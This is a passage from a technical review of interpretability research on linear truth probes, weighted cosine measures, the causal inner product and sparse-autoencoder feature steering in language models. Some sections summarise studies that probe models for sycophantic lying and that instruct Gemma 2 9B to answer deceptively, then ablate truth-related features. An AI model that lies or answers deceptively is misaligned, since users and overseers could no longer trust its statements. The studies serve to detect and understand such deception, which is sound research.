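Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. In the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on ordinary truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they reached 0.62 and 0.59, and the probes' directions were further apart. These probes used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, than those in the main experiment. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with the stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not test that explanation by intervening, and a model could become more sycophantic for reasons that also happen to move the directions apart.

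Ying and colleagues attribute the modest correlation that Azizian and colleagues found to the use of plain cosine. They may be right, but a better measure of angle would not change the failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues observed directly. The more important disagreement is over what those failures imply. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several separate geometries of truth. Ying and colleagues reply that a shared direction may exist even if no probe trained on a single kind of data finds it. In their experiments, a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them.

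The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. Adding up the seven specialised probes' weights worked about as well, which they took as further evidence that the directions were separate. A direction that works on all seven datasets may therefore be just a sum of directions that each work on some of them. That would also explain why a probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh. Ying and colleagues likewise warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

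### Why the weighted cosine predicts performance

An R² of 0.98 is unusually high for experiments of this kind. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Take two classes of equal size, such as true and false statements, and a probe trained on some other dataset. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the difference between a random true statement's score and a random false one's has a mean of s and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

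AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The weighted cosine compares this probe with a reference probe trained on the target data. The exact formula is

cos_Σ = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

where z is the reference probe's own value of s, the highest that any linear probe can reach. As z grows, this approaches

s / √(4 + s²)

If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its score is practically the label, so the weighted cosine is practically the correlation between the first probe's score and the label. If we code the label as ½ or −½ and measure scores in units of the within-class standard deviation, the covariance between the first probe's score and the label is s/4. The label's standard deviation is ½. The score's variance is 1 within the classes plus s²/4 between them, so its standard deviation is √(1 + s²/4). Dividing the covariance by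 both standard deviations gives the formula for the limit.

Both AUROC and the weighted cosine rise steeply around s = 0 and flatten as s grows, so the curve of one plotted against the other is nearly straight. The last column of the table gives the AUROC that a straight line through the centre of that curve would predict from the weighted cosine.

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine | AUROC on the straight line |
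|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The line has a slope of 1/√π, about 0.564. It would reach an AUROC of 1.06 at a cosine of 1, which is impossible, so the true curve has to flatten near the top, as the measured results do.

The pattern also held beyond the original experiment. Ying and colleagues tested three models, several layers and 24 datasets, which covered truthfulness, gender and general language tasks such as judging a review's sentiment. The weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the plain cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. The weighting had to include the correlations between dimensions. On the general language tasks, R² was 0.94 with the full covariance matrix but 0.002 with only the variance of each coordinate.

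The proof also predicts four conditions under which the straight line should fail:

| Condition | Why the line fails | R² | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the covariance within classes instead of the total covariance | The cosine becomes s/z, which does not flatten as AUROC does | 0.83 | Real |
| A reference probe far from the best linear one, such as the difference between class averages | The formula assumes the best linear probe | 0.79 | Real |
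| Classes that even the best probe separates poorly | Each task has a line with its own slope | 0.67 | Simulated |
| Very unequal class sizes | The slope depends on the proportions | 0.84 | Simulated |

In the first case, a higher cosine still means a higher AUROC for any one task, but the relationship is nonlinear. The last case matters for detecting rare events, and lies are probably rare in ordinary use.

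The reference probe needs labelled data from the target task, and anyone who has such data can measure the first probe's AUROC directly instead of predicting it. Ying and colleagues suggest that methods for finding a truth direction without labels might one day supply the reference probe. The derivation also makes the high R² less surprising, because the weighted cosine is nearly a correlation with the target labels. The weighted cosine is useful mainly because it shows which part of the angle between two probes matters for classification.

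Unlike the plain cosine, the weighted cosine depends on the data, so the same two probes can read nearly the same information on one dataset and different information on another.

### Reading truth without steering towards it

In the February paper, Ying and colleagues also tested what truth directions do when added to the activations. They first separated general truth directions from specific ones. To find the general directions, they trained a probe on all kinds of data together, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. The first of these domain-general directions classified every kind of data with at least 85% accuracy. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on one kind of data at a time. The resulting domain-specific directions worked well on the kind of data they were trained on but were near chance on the others.

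They then steered Llama 8B with 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both classes of direction can tell true statements from false ones, but on average their effects on the answers had opposite signs.

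Steering had the largest effects, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. It had very little effect when the model favoured the wrong one, so it mostly changed the model's confidence and rarely its choice. The effective domain-specific directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the correct one almost unchanged. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more.

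Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the test may have suited the domain-specific directions. SimpleQA asks for facts, and many of those directions came from factual data, whereas the general direction also had to distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones. In support of this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Second, a probe may be able to find a general direction by combining several domain-specific ones, even if only the domain-specific ones affect the model's output. A general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

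The second explanation seems incomplete. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, adding a combination of helpful directions should also help. The harm would have to come from nonlinear effects or from harmful directions in the combination, such as the sycophancy direction, which leads back to the first explanation. The experiment's domain-specific directions also can't be the ones that were combined, because the procedure made them orthogonal to the general direction. Steering on questions that test several kinds of honesty would help decide between the explanations. The experiment used one model and one set of factual questions, and the effects were small. It shows that a direction that is good for reading out truth does not necessarily help when used for steering, but it does not establish that general truth directions are useless for steering.

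### Weights that read and vectors that write

A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that they behave differently when the coordinates change. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation vector h into Ah, a steering vector v must become Av to have the same effect, while a probe's weights w must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same scores. The two rules coincide for rotations but not for most other matrices. Turning a probe into a steering vector therefore requires choosing an inner product, and steering with the probe's weights unchanged implicitly chooses the ordinary dot product.

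In the skewed network from the section on networks that compute the same function, a perfectly accurate probe for the first feature would, if used as a steering vector, change the second feature nearly as much as the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436) represent the two features, and the weights (1, −2.064) and (0, 2.294) read them. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden vector raises the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the first feature's reading weights, (1, −2.064), raises the first reading by 5.26 and lowers the second by 4.73.

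In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that a feature's vector can be almost orthogonal to the probe weights that read it, and that probes for different features can point in almost the same direction. They also prove that neither can happen if all the vectors and probe weights have lengths close to 1. The probe weights in the skewed network have a length of 2.29.

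Multiplying a probe by the covariance matrix also converts it into a steering vector. If w holds the weights of the best linear probe for two classes, and Σ is the covariance within the classes, then Σw points along the difference between the class averages, which researchers often use for steering. Suppose the best probes for two tasks are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the covariance within the classes has variances of 100 and 1. The probes have a cosine of −0.8, so the concepts look almost opposite. But the corresponding steering vectors are (100, 3) and (100, −3), whose cosine of 0.998 makes the concepts look almost identical. The same disagreement occurred in the skewed network.

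### The causal inner product

An older proposal for replacing the plain cosine tries to connect reading and steering from the start. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, consider only the last step of a language model, which turns a final activation vector λ into probabilities for the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has its own vector γ(y), and

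P(y | λ) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

As with the queries and keys of an attention head, these dot products do not determine the angles between the vectors. Park and colleagues therefore conclude that fitting the probabilities cannot identify one correct inner product, and that there is no particular reason to expect the ordinary one to reflect meaning.

They choose one by a principle about concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" include every combination of English or French with male or female. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, since a word cannot undergo both changes at once. A causal inner product is one that makes all separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the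 value of one separable concept is uncorrelated with that of another. This leads to a family of possible inner products, from which they take the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors. They say that they have no principle for preferring this member of the family to the others.

A causal inner product also converts reading directions into steering vectors. The average difference between the token vectors in pairs such as "king" and "queen" gives a direction for reading gender from λ. Multiplying this direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector that, in theory, changes the gender of the next word without changing any separable concept. In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues added this vector after the words "Long live the". "Queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" eventually fell out of the top five. Across a set of similar prompts, the gender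 vector did not affect whether "King" was more likely than "king".

They also compared 27 concepts under both inner products. In LLaMA-2, most separable pairs were already nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which surprised them, but the causal inner product did better in some cases. The direction from common words to rare ones had high ordinary cosines with many separable concepts, but much lower causal cosines. The direction from English to French had low ordinary cosines with other changes of language, but high causal cosines with French to German and French to Spanish. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect the concepts' meaning, but the causal one did.

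The causal inner product and the covariance-weighted cosine both replace the plain cosine, but for different purposes:

| | Covariance-weighted cosine | Causal inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Directions compared | Probes at any layer | Differences between token vectors at the output |
| Source of the weighting | Activations on one dataset | All token vectors in the vocabulary |
| Data needed for a concept | Labelled examples | Pairs of words that differ in one concept |
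| Purpose | To show whether two probes separate the same cases | To make separable concepts orthogonal and to link reading with steering |

The causal inner product is limited by its need for word pairs, and Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy with pairs of single tokens. They mainly object that dividing by the covariance makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented system of categories would then fit the theory. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but the effect remains strong. When Golechha and colleagues applied a later version of the method to emotions, words for joy were spread around zero on the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. The objection does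 not apply to all of Park and colleagues' results, since related changes of language had high causal cosines and the steering experiments did not depend on orthogonality alone.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the particular directions in Cov(γ) matter. They tried to map concepts between languages by rotating one language's vectors to match the other's, either directly or after rescaling both sets with the covariance of the token vectors. As a control, they rescaled with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances but random directions. Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, rescaling with the real matrix beat direct rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and rescaling with the fake ones in 51.0%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). This is evidence against using the causal inner product for translation between languages. Park and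 colleagues had not proposed that use, and the result does not test their claims about steering or separable concepts.

Acharya and colleagues also found that concepts tend to lie along different dimensions in the token vectors and in the activations. In the four models they checked, differences between the token vectors of word pairs lay mostly along dimensions in which token vectors vary a lot. The corresponding differences between activations lay more along dimensions in which token vectors vary little, and in 13 of the 17 models this tendency was stronger than for random directions. Park and colleagues' steering formula roughly predicts this contrast, because multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ shrinks a vector most along the dimensions with the highest variance. The angle between two concepts can therefore differ between the token vectors and the activations.

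## Whether close dictionary features have the same effect

If two features have close decoder directions, steering with either one changes the activations in almost the same way. However, later layers may respond mainly to the small difference between the two changes. Algebra shows how much difference a given angle allows, and experiments on trained networks show how well angles predict effects.

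### What an angle guarantees

Take a single output score, such as the score a model gives the token "True" minus the score it gives "False". Let g be the gradient of this score with respect to the activation vector, which lists how fast the score rises as each coordinate increases. A push of small length ε along a unit vector d changes the score by about

ε (g · d)

Suppose that one decoder direction, d₁, is orthogonal to g, so a small push along it has no effect on the score. A second direction can have a cosine of c with the first and still spend the rest of its length pointing along the gradient:

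d₂ = c d₁ + √(1 − c²) g/‖g‖

The effect of d₂ per unit of push is √(1 − c²) ‖g‖, which is 0.436‖g‖ when the cosine c is 0.9. The largest possible effect is ‖g‖, and a random direction in 4096 dimensions typically has an effect of about ‖g‖/64. So d₂ has about 28 times the effect of a random direction, while its close neighbour d₁ has none.

| Cosine between two directions | Angle | Largest possible effect of one if the other has none | Compared with a random direction in 4096 dimensions |
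|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.866‖g‖ | 55 times |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.714‖g‖ | 46 times |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.436‖g‖ | 28 times |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.141‖g‖ | 9 times |
| 0.999 | 3° | 0.045‖g‖ | 3 times |

Closeness guarantees a shared effect only when the first feature's own effect is large enough. If d₁ is at an angle θ to the gradient and d₂ is at an angle φ to d₁, then d₂ is at most θ + φ from the gradient. So d₂ is certain to push the score the same way as d₁ only if θ + φ is below 90 degrees. This requires d₁ to have an effect of more than √(1 − c²) ‖g‖, where c = cos φ. With the same numbers as before and a cosine of 0.9, a feature must have at least 28 times the effect of a random direction before all its neighbours are certain to push the same way.

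That is the worst case. If the part of d₂ perpendicular to d₁ pointed in a random direction, it would hardly change the effect. For a feature with 10 times the effect of a random direction, neighbours at a cosine of 0.9 would have about 9 times the effect of a random direction, give or take 0.4, so the angle would predict their effect very well.

The perpendicular part is probably not random, though. It distinguishes two features that the SAE learned separately, and the network may well use that distinction. Zhang and Wang's feature for "they" and their feature for "he" and "she" had a decoder cosine of 0.76. The part that distinguishes these features should matter more than the part they share for a score that compares "are" with "is" as the next word.

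### Angles after the later layers

A language model produces a score for every token, and each score has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives a matrix J, the Jacobian, and a small push along d changes the whole list of scores in proportion to Jd. The cosine in Suvorikova and colleagues' formula for causal similarity is the one between Jd₁ and Jd₂:

cos_J(d₁, d₂) = d₁ᵀJᵀJd₂ / √(d₁ᵀJᵀJd₁ · d₂ᵀJᵀJd₂)

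This is the covariance-weighted cosine with JᵀJ in place of the covariance matrix, so it weights each dimension by how strongly the later layers respond to it rather than by how much the data vary along it. If the later layers amplify the second of two dimensions ten times as much as the first, the cosine between (3, 1) and (3, −1) falls from 0.8 to −0.83, as it did for the two probes with those weights.

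Changes in the scores matter only if they change the model's probabilities, and raising every score equally does not. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, therefore replace JᵀJ with a matrix

G = JᵀHJ

Here J covers only the layers up to the final activation vector, and H is the covariance of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its current probability. A small push δ changes the model's prediction by about ½ δᵀGδ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

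Wang and colleagues computed G for GPT-2 Small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. At each layer, the effective rank of G, roughly the number of dimensions that account for most of it, was between about 15 and 130 (2% to 17% of the total). In the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, it was fewer than about eight of the 4096 dimensions (0.2%), although the researchers examined only 50 directions in these models. For a given input, most of the dimensions included in a plain cosine therefore have little effect on the next token.

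Steering was less precise with ordinary geometry than with G. The researchers used each to steer the models towards other forms of a verb, such as "runs" instead of "run". For the same change in the verb, ordinary geometry disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens a median of 1.30 times as much as G in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times as much in Llama and 2.45 times as much in Qwen. The difference was no longer significant in the deepest layers tested in the two larger models. The experiments covered only three verb forms.

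J and H both depend on the activation vector, so two features can have similar effects on one prompt and different effects on another. Even a single feature's effect can vary, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives the example of a feature that supports copying. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require higher scores for different tokens, so the feature's effect changes with the prompt even though its role stays the same. The paper examined 239 features with such roles in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. It could not define a geometry of effects for 159 of them, and it rarely found a stable low-dimensional pattern among the other 80.

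One could average JᵀJ over many inputs to get a single measure for a layer. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimate that this average has an effective rank of about 1,990 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. The estimate is very rough. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, though the rank cannot exceed 2,304. If the estimate is roughly right, most dimensions matter for some inputs even though few matter for any one input. The average would then hide much of the variation across inputs in how similar two features' effects are.

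### Features that track inputs and features that drive outputs

Arad and colleagues gave dictionary features input and output scores, which separate features that mainly record what the model has just read from those that mainly raise the probability of particular next tokens. A feature's role depends strongly on its depth. In a random sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in the layers between scored low on both, perhaps because they affect the output only through later computation.

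The output score requires only one run of the model, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and it was a good predictor of how well a feature steers. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature and counted how many of its promoted tokens appeared in texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. Keeping only high-scoring features also raised the average within the later layers, from about 0.8, so features there still differ considerably in how well they drive the output.

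Arad and colleagues' headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares their filtered features with scores that other researchers had published for SAE steering on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Their unfiltered features already did better than those scores, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. It raised their own score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high.

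Close neighbours can differ in role because an SAE's training loss measures how well it reconstructs the activation vector, not how later layers use the result. A component that records the current word counts as much in this loss as an equally large component that determines the next word. Two decoder directions can therefore share a large component that describes the input, while only one also has a component that later layers turn into a prediction. The directions d₁ and d₂ above are an example if d₁ records the current word and the gradient points along the component that drives the output.

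Some features have both roles. One fires on "contact", and steering with it made the model write "lenses" over and over. A neighbouring feature for "contact" as a verb might share the component for the word but lack the one that leads to "lenses". Arad and colleagues scored features individually, so their results don't show how often neighbours differ in role. Still, the possibility is a reason not to infer a feature's effect from its label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) says that a label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis".

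### Close matches in a toy model

To test this directly, researchers would take many pairs of close dictionary features, steer with each feature separately on the same prompts, and compare the changes in output. Three studies from 2026 test the link between angles and effects less directly.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a toy model of superposition, whose true features are known, that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The model learned to represent 22 features and dropped the other ten. The author trained two SAEs with 128 dictionary features each on the compressed vectors, a good one that allowed four active features at a time and a degraded one that allowed 13. Each represented feature was then paired with the dictionary feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. The next step was to switch on one true feature at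 a time, remove its match, and compute

specificity = drop in the target's output / average change in the other outputs

The median specificity was 169 for the good dictionary and zero for the degraded one, where 17 of the 22 matches, including the one with a cosine of 0.92, never fired for their targets. The paper's abstract says that up to 77% of features that passed its 0.90 threshold were inert, but that figure is 17 out of all 22 matches, whether or not they passed. Only about 11% of the targets had a match above the threshold in the degraded dictionary.

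The correlation of 0.657 between cosine and the logarithm of specificity came from pooling the two dictionaries. In a later run with stricter numerical settings, the correlation was 0.859 among matches that fired in the good dictionary and 0.471 in the degraded one. Cosine therefore predicted specificity less well in the degraded dictionary, which most needed checking.

The good dictionary also had two matches with cosines above 0.999 that never fired. Both involve opposite directions, so they are weak evidence against inferring shared function from closeness. The toy model had placed some pairs of features at 1 and −1 along the same line, as models of superposition often do. The SAE learned one dictionary feature for the line, which fired for one member of the pair and never for the other. Because the matching ignored sign, it counted the dictionary feature as a nearly perfect match for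 both. In the later run, opposite pairs accounted for every inert match above the threshold except one at 0.924, which fired or stayed silent depending on the software build.

Steering with these silent matches worked very well. Pushing along one of them with the sign reversed raised the target's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. The decoder direction therefore had the effect its angle suggested. Ablating the feature did nothing only because the encoder never activated it.

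However, the angle between two directions predicts whether they have the same effect better in the toy model than it would in a language model. The toy model's output for a feature depends on the dot product between the compressed vector and that feature's direction, so the gradient g points along the feature's direction, and adding any nearby direction to the vector must raise the output. In a language model, the gradient through the later layers need not point along the direction that represents the feature.

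The paper also tested the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match above the threshold, and one of those matches never fired. The median specificity of the seven was 1.63, so removing a match typically affected its own concept only slightly more than the others. With only seven cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 5.34. One dictionary feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Each concept direction came from only eight positive and eight negative prompts, so the directions may have shared a component unrelated to the concepts.

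### Removing the features closest to a truth probe

In *Decodability is not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in a real language model. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. In the middle of the network, a truth direction from earlier research separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each feature's decoder direction d aligned with the truth direction w, measured as |w · d|. They also ranked the features by the gradient of the "True" score minus the "False" score with respect to each feature's strength.

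The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers removed different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Each result is an average over five runs of 600 statements.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
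| 16 features chosen by alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the truth direction | 6.8% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the most aligned features flipped about ten times as many answers as removing random ones, so alignment was informative. But the random sets matched the others only in size. Few dictionary features fire on any given token, so most of the random ones were probably inactive and removing them had no effect, which exaggerates the gap.

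Tiwari and colleagues found the best set of 16 features by giving every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and training the weights to reproduce the truth probe's score from as few features as possible. This method favours features that both align with the probe and fire strongly. They did not train the weights on the model's answers, but removing these 16 features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole truth direction. Only three of them were among the 16 features most aligned with the probe.

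The gradient formula helps to explain these results. Removing a feature that fires with strength f changes the output score by about

−f (g · d)

The alignment ranking replaces g with the probe's weights w and leaves out f. The gradient ranking uses the correct g but also leaves out f, and its correlation with the features' average activation was only 0.07. Choosing features by both alignment and activation includes f. None of the rankings used the complete product.

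The model's answer depended less on the most aligned features than on those chosen by alignment and gradient, and inactivity can't fully explain why. Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the other set, and shifted the probe's score about three times as far.

Choosing features by alignment and gradient seems to work because the selected features mostly push the answer the same way. Tiwari and colleagues suggest instead that it keeps features that are both active and aligned, which is doubtful because neither ranking measures activity. In a test on 800 statements, removing the selected features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". When the researchers removed more of the features that ranked high on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features and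 then fell to 10% with 126. The lower-ranked features had been pushing the other way, so even features that align with the truth direction and matter to the output can have opposite effects.

The model's accuracy under the instruction to deceive fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make it honest. The study covers only one model, one layer, one SAE and a task with two possible answers. The 16 most aligned features are the closest in this dictionary to the truth direction, but they may not be close to it in absolute terms.

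### Whether influential features have closer neighbours

Sarkar and Deka tested whether influential features lie in a special part of the dictionary. For each feature in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they multiplied its strength by the gradient of a loss that measured how much the model's predictions changed, and used the average size of this product as the feature's score. The rankings in the truth experiment did not use this product. Sarkar and Deka called the top 2% of features, or 328 of 16,384, causal. These features had the same average cosine to the rest of the dictionary as control features matched for magnitude, and the result held for larger dictionaries.

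So a feature's average closeness to all the others did not indicate whether it was influential. But this average barely reflects a feature's immediate neighbourhood. Fifty neighbours with a cosine of 0.5 would raise the average over 16,383 other features by only 0.0015. The study also did not compare the effects of influential features with those of their neighbours. These effects could be similar even if influential features have the same average closeness as others.

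The measure of influence agreed well with exact tests that replaced a feature's activation with its value from another input (a rank correlation of 0.84 on 1,000 features). But its correlation with the effect of setting features to zero was only 0.36, so ablation might identify a rather different set of influential features.

Another experiment by Sarkar and Deka shows that the effect of a decoder direction also depends on when its encoder activates it. They shuffled the decoder directions among the features, which leaves the collection of directions and the angles between them unchanged. The number of features above the same threshold of influence fell from 328 to 170.

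They also tried to recover 50 known causal directions in a synthetic model with 64 dimensions, and recovered none even at a cosine threshold of 0.3. This looks more like a fault in the test than evidence about geometry. In 64 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125. If the method had selected ten features at random and compared each with all 50 causal directions, about four of the 500 comparisons should have passed 0.3.

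### When neighbours help with steering

Two neighbouring features with the same effect might both look unimportant if a researcher ablates them one at a time. When an SAE splits a concept across several features, removing one may leave the others to produce the same behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's personas, gives this as a reason to steer in both directions instead of ablating.

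Steering with neighbouring features together has had some success. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) began with standard methods that rank features by how differently they activate on desired and undesired text. They kept a core of top-ranked features, added their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, and gave closer neighbours more weight. When they used this method to make Gemma 2 2B write less toxic text, it succeeded on 68% to 72% of prompts, depending on the ranking method. That was 2 to 6 percentage points more than with the same core and randomly chosen extra features, and 1 to 2 points more than with the original ranking.

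The neighbours were therefore more useful than random additions, but they shared more than closeness, since Liu and colleagues drew them from a pool of features that already ranked fairly high for the task. Adding neighbours may also simply make the push stronger. The sum of two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.2 is about 10% longer than the sum of two orthogonal ones, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* accounts for such differences when it steers with several features at once. Very large neighbourhoods diluted the effect.

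In their examples, a higher cosine did not always mean a more relevant neighbour. A feature for anger had neighbours for profanity and strong negative emotions at cosines of only about 0.2, while a feature for differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors at 0.44.

Khan and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary often need weaker steering to make a model refuse requests. They suggest that steering along one feature also activates its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of other features (0.129 compared with 0.038).

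The later layers receive only the activation vector plus the push, so their response cannot depend on which other directions an SAE happened to learn. Recruitment therefore can't literally be what happens inside the model. At most, a crowded neighbourhood can be a sign that the push is in a direction the later layers respond to strongly. For example, a feature close to a refusal direction would be easy to steer with, and its neighbours would tend to be close to that direction too.

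This would also explain why the sign is unreliable. Crowding no longer predicted the required strength in the deepest layer of Gemma 2 2B that Khan and colleagues tested. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation was about zero among features that could induce enough refusals. Features that could not tended to have more crowded neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

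## Following features from one layer to the next by angle

Researchers also use angles to trace features from layer to layer. They train a separate SAE at each layer, and if a feature at layer 8 has nearly the same decoder direction as one at layer 7, they infer that the network carried the earlier feature forward. This is a causal claim because it implies that removing the earlier feature should weaken the later one.

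### Why a direction can survive a layer

Each layer adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from its attention heads and one from a feed-forward network, the MLP, which processes each token separately. The stream after layer i is therefore

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention output and mᵢ the MLP output. A vector that layer 3 adds is therefore still part of the sum after layer 4, pointing the same way, unless something cancels it. An SAE trained on the later layer is likely to learn that direction again.

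If layers mostly carry vectors forward, the activation vectors at adjacent layers should be similar. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that they are, and more so in larger models. They also trained a single SAE on every layer at once, expecting its features to switch on at one layer and stay on. A typical feature fired at several layers over many tokens, but often at only one layer for any given token, so carrying a vector forward evidently doesn't guarantee that the same feature keeps firing.

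A newly computed feature need not point in a similar direction to the features it was computed from. An MLP neuron that fires when the directions for "France" and "capital" are both present could write along a direction for "Paris" that is orthogonal to both. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the directions that MLP neurons read with those they write. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 75% of neurons wrote along a direction whose cosine with each of their two reading directions was below 0.5 in absolute value. The paper calls these neurons orthogonal, although many of them still wrote in directions partly aligned with, or opposed to, those they read. For whole layers, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes updates that are nearly orthogonal to the residual stream in the middle of the network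 and more aligned with it later.

### Matching by firing and matching by angle

Researchers can also match features across layers by their activations instead of their angles. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and compared when features in adjacent layers fired. One of their measures was the ordinary correlation between two features' activation strengths. Two others were necessity, the share of tokens activating the later feature that also activated the earlier one, and sufficiency, the share of tokens activating the earlier feature that also activated the later one.

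Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. A feature for the word "panic" passed through several layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. Some new features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. For example, a feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two earlier features did, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. When they removed earlier features one at a time, the average effect on later features grew with similarity on every measure they used, but they describe the link as weak.

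They also tried decoder cosine but dropped it after unpromising early results. They suggest it might fail because the stream's internal organisation may change from layer to layer, and because cosine doesn't depend on the data passing through the model.

The first of these problems seems to occur at the first layer of GPT-2. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same published SAEs and found that 86.8% of the features in the first dictionary had no counterpart in the second with a cosine above 0.3. Between the second and third dictionaries, 16.0% had no such counterpart. Yet when Balcells and colleagues matched features by correlation, they found that more features persisted in the early layers than in the late ones, and the "panic" feature in the first dictionary had a correlation of 0.97 with its successor. The first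 dictionary describes the stream before any layer has added to it. A plausible explanation is that the first layer rewrites each token's vector, so many features still fire on the same words but have new directions. Matching by angle would then count them as lost.

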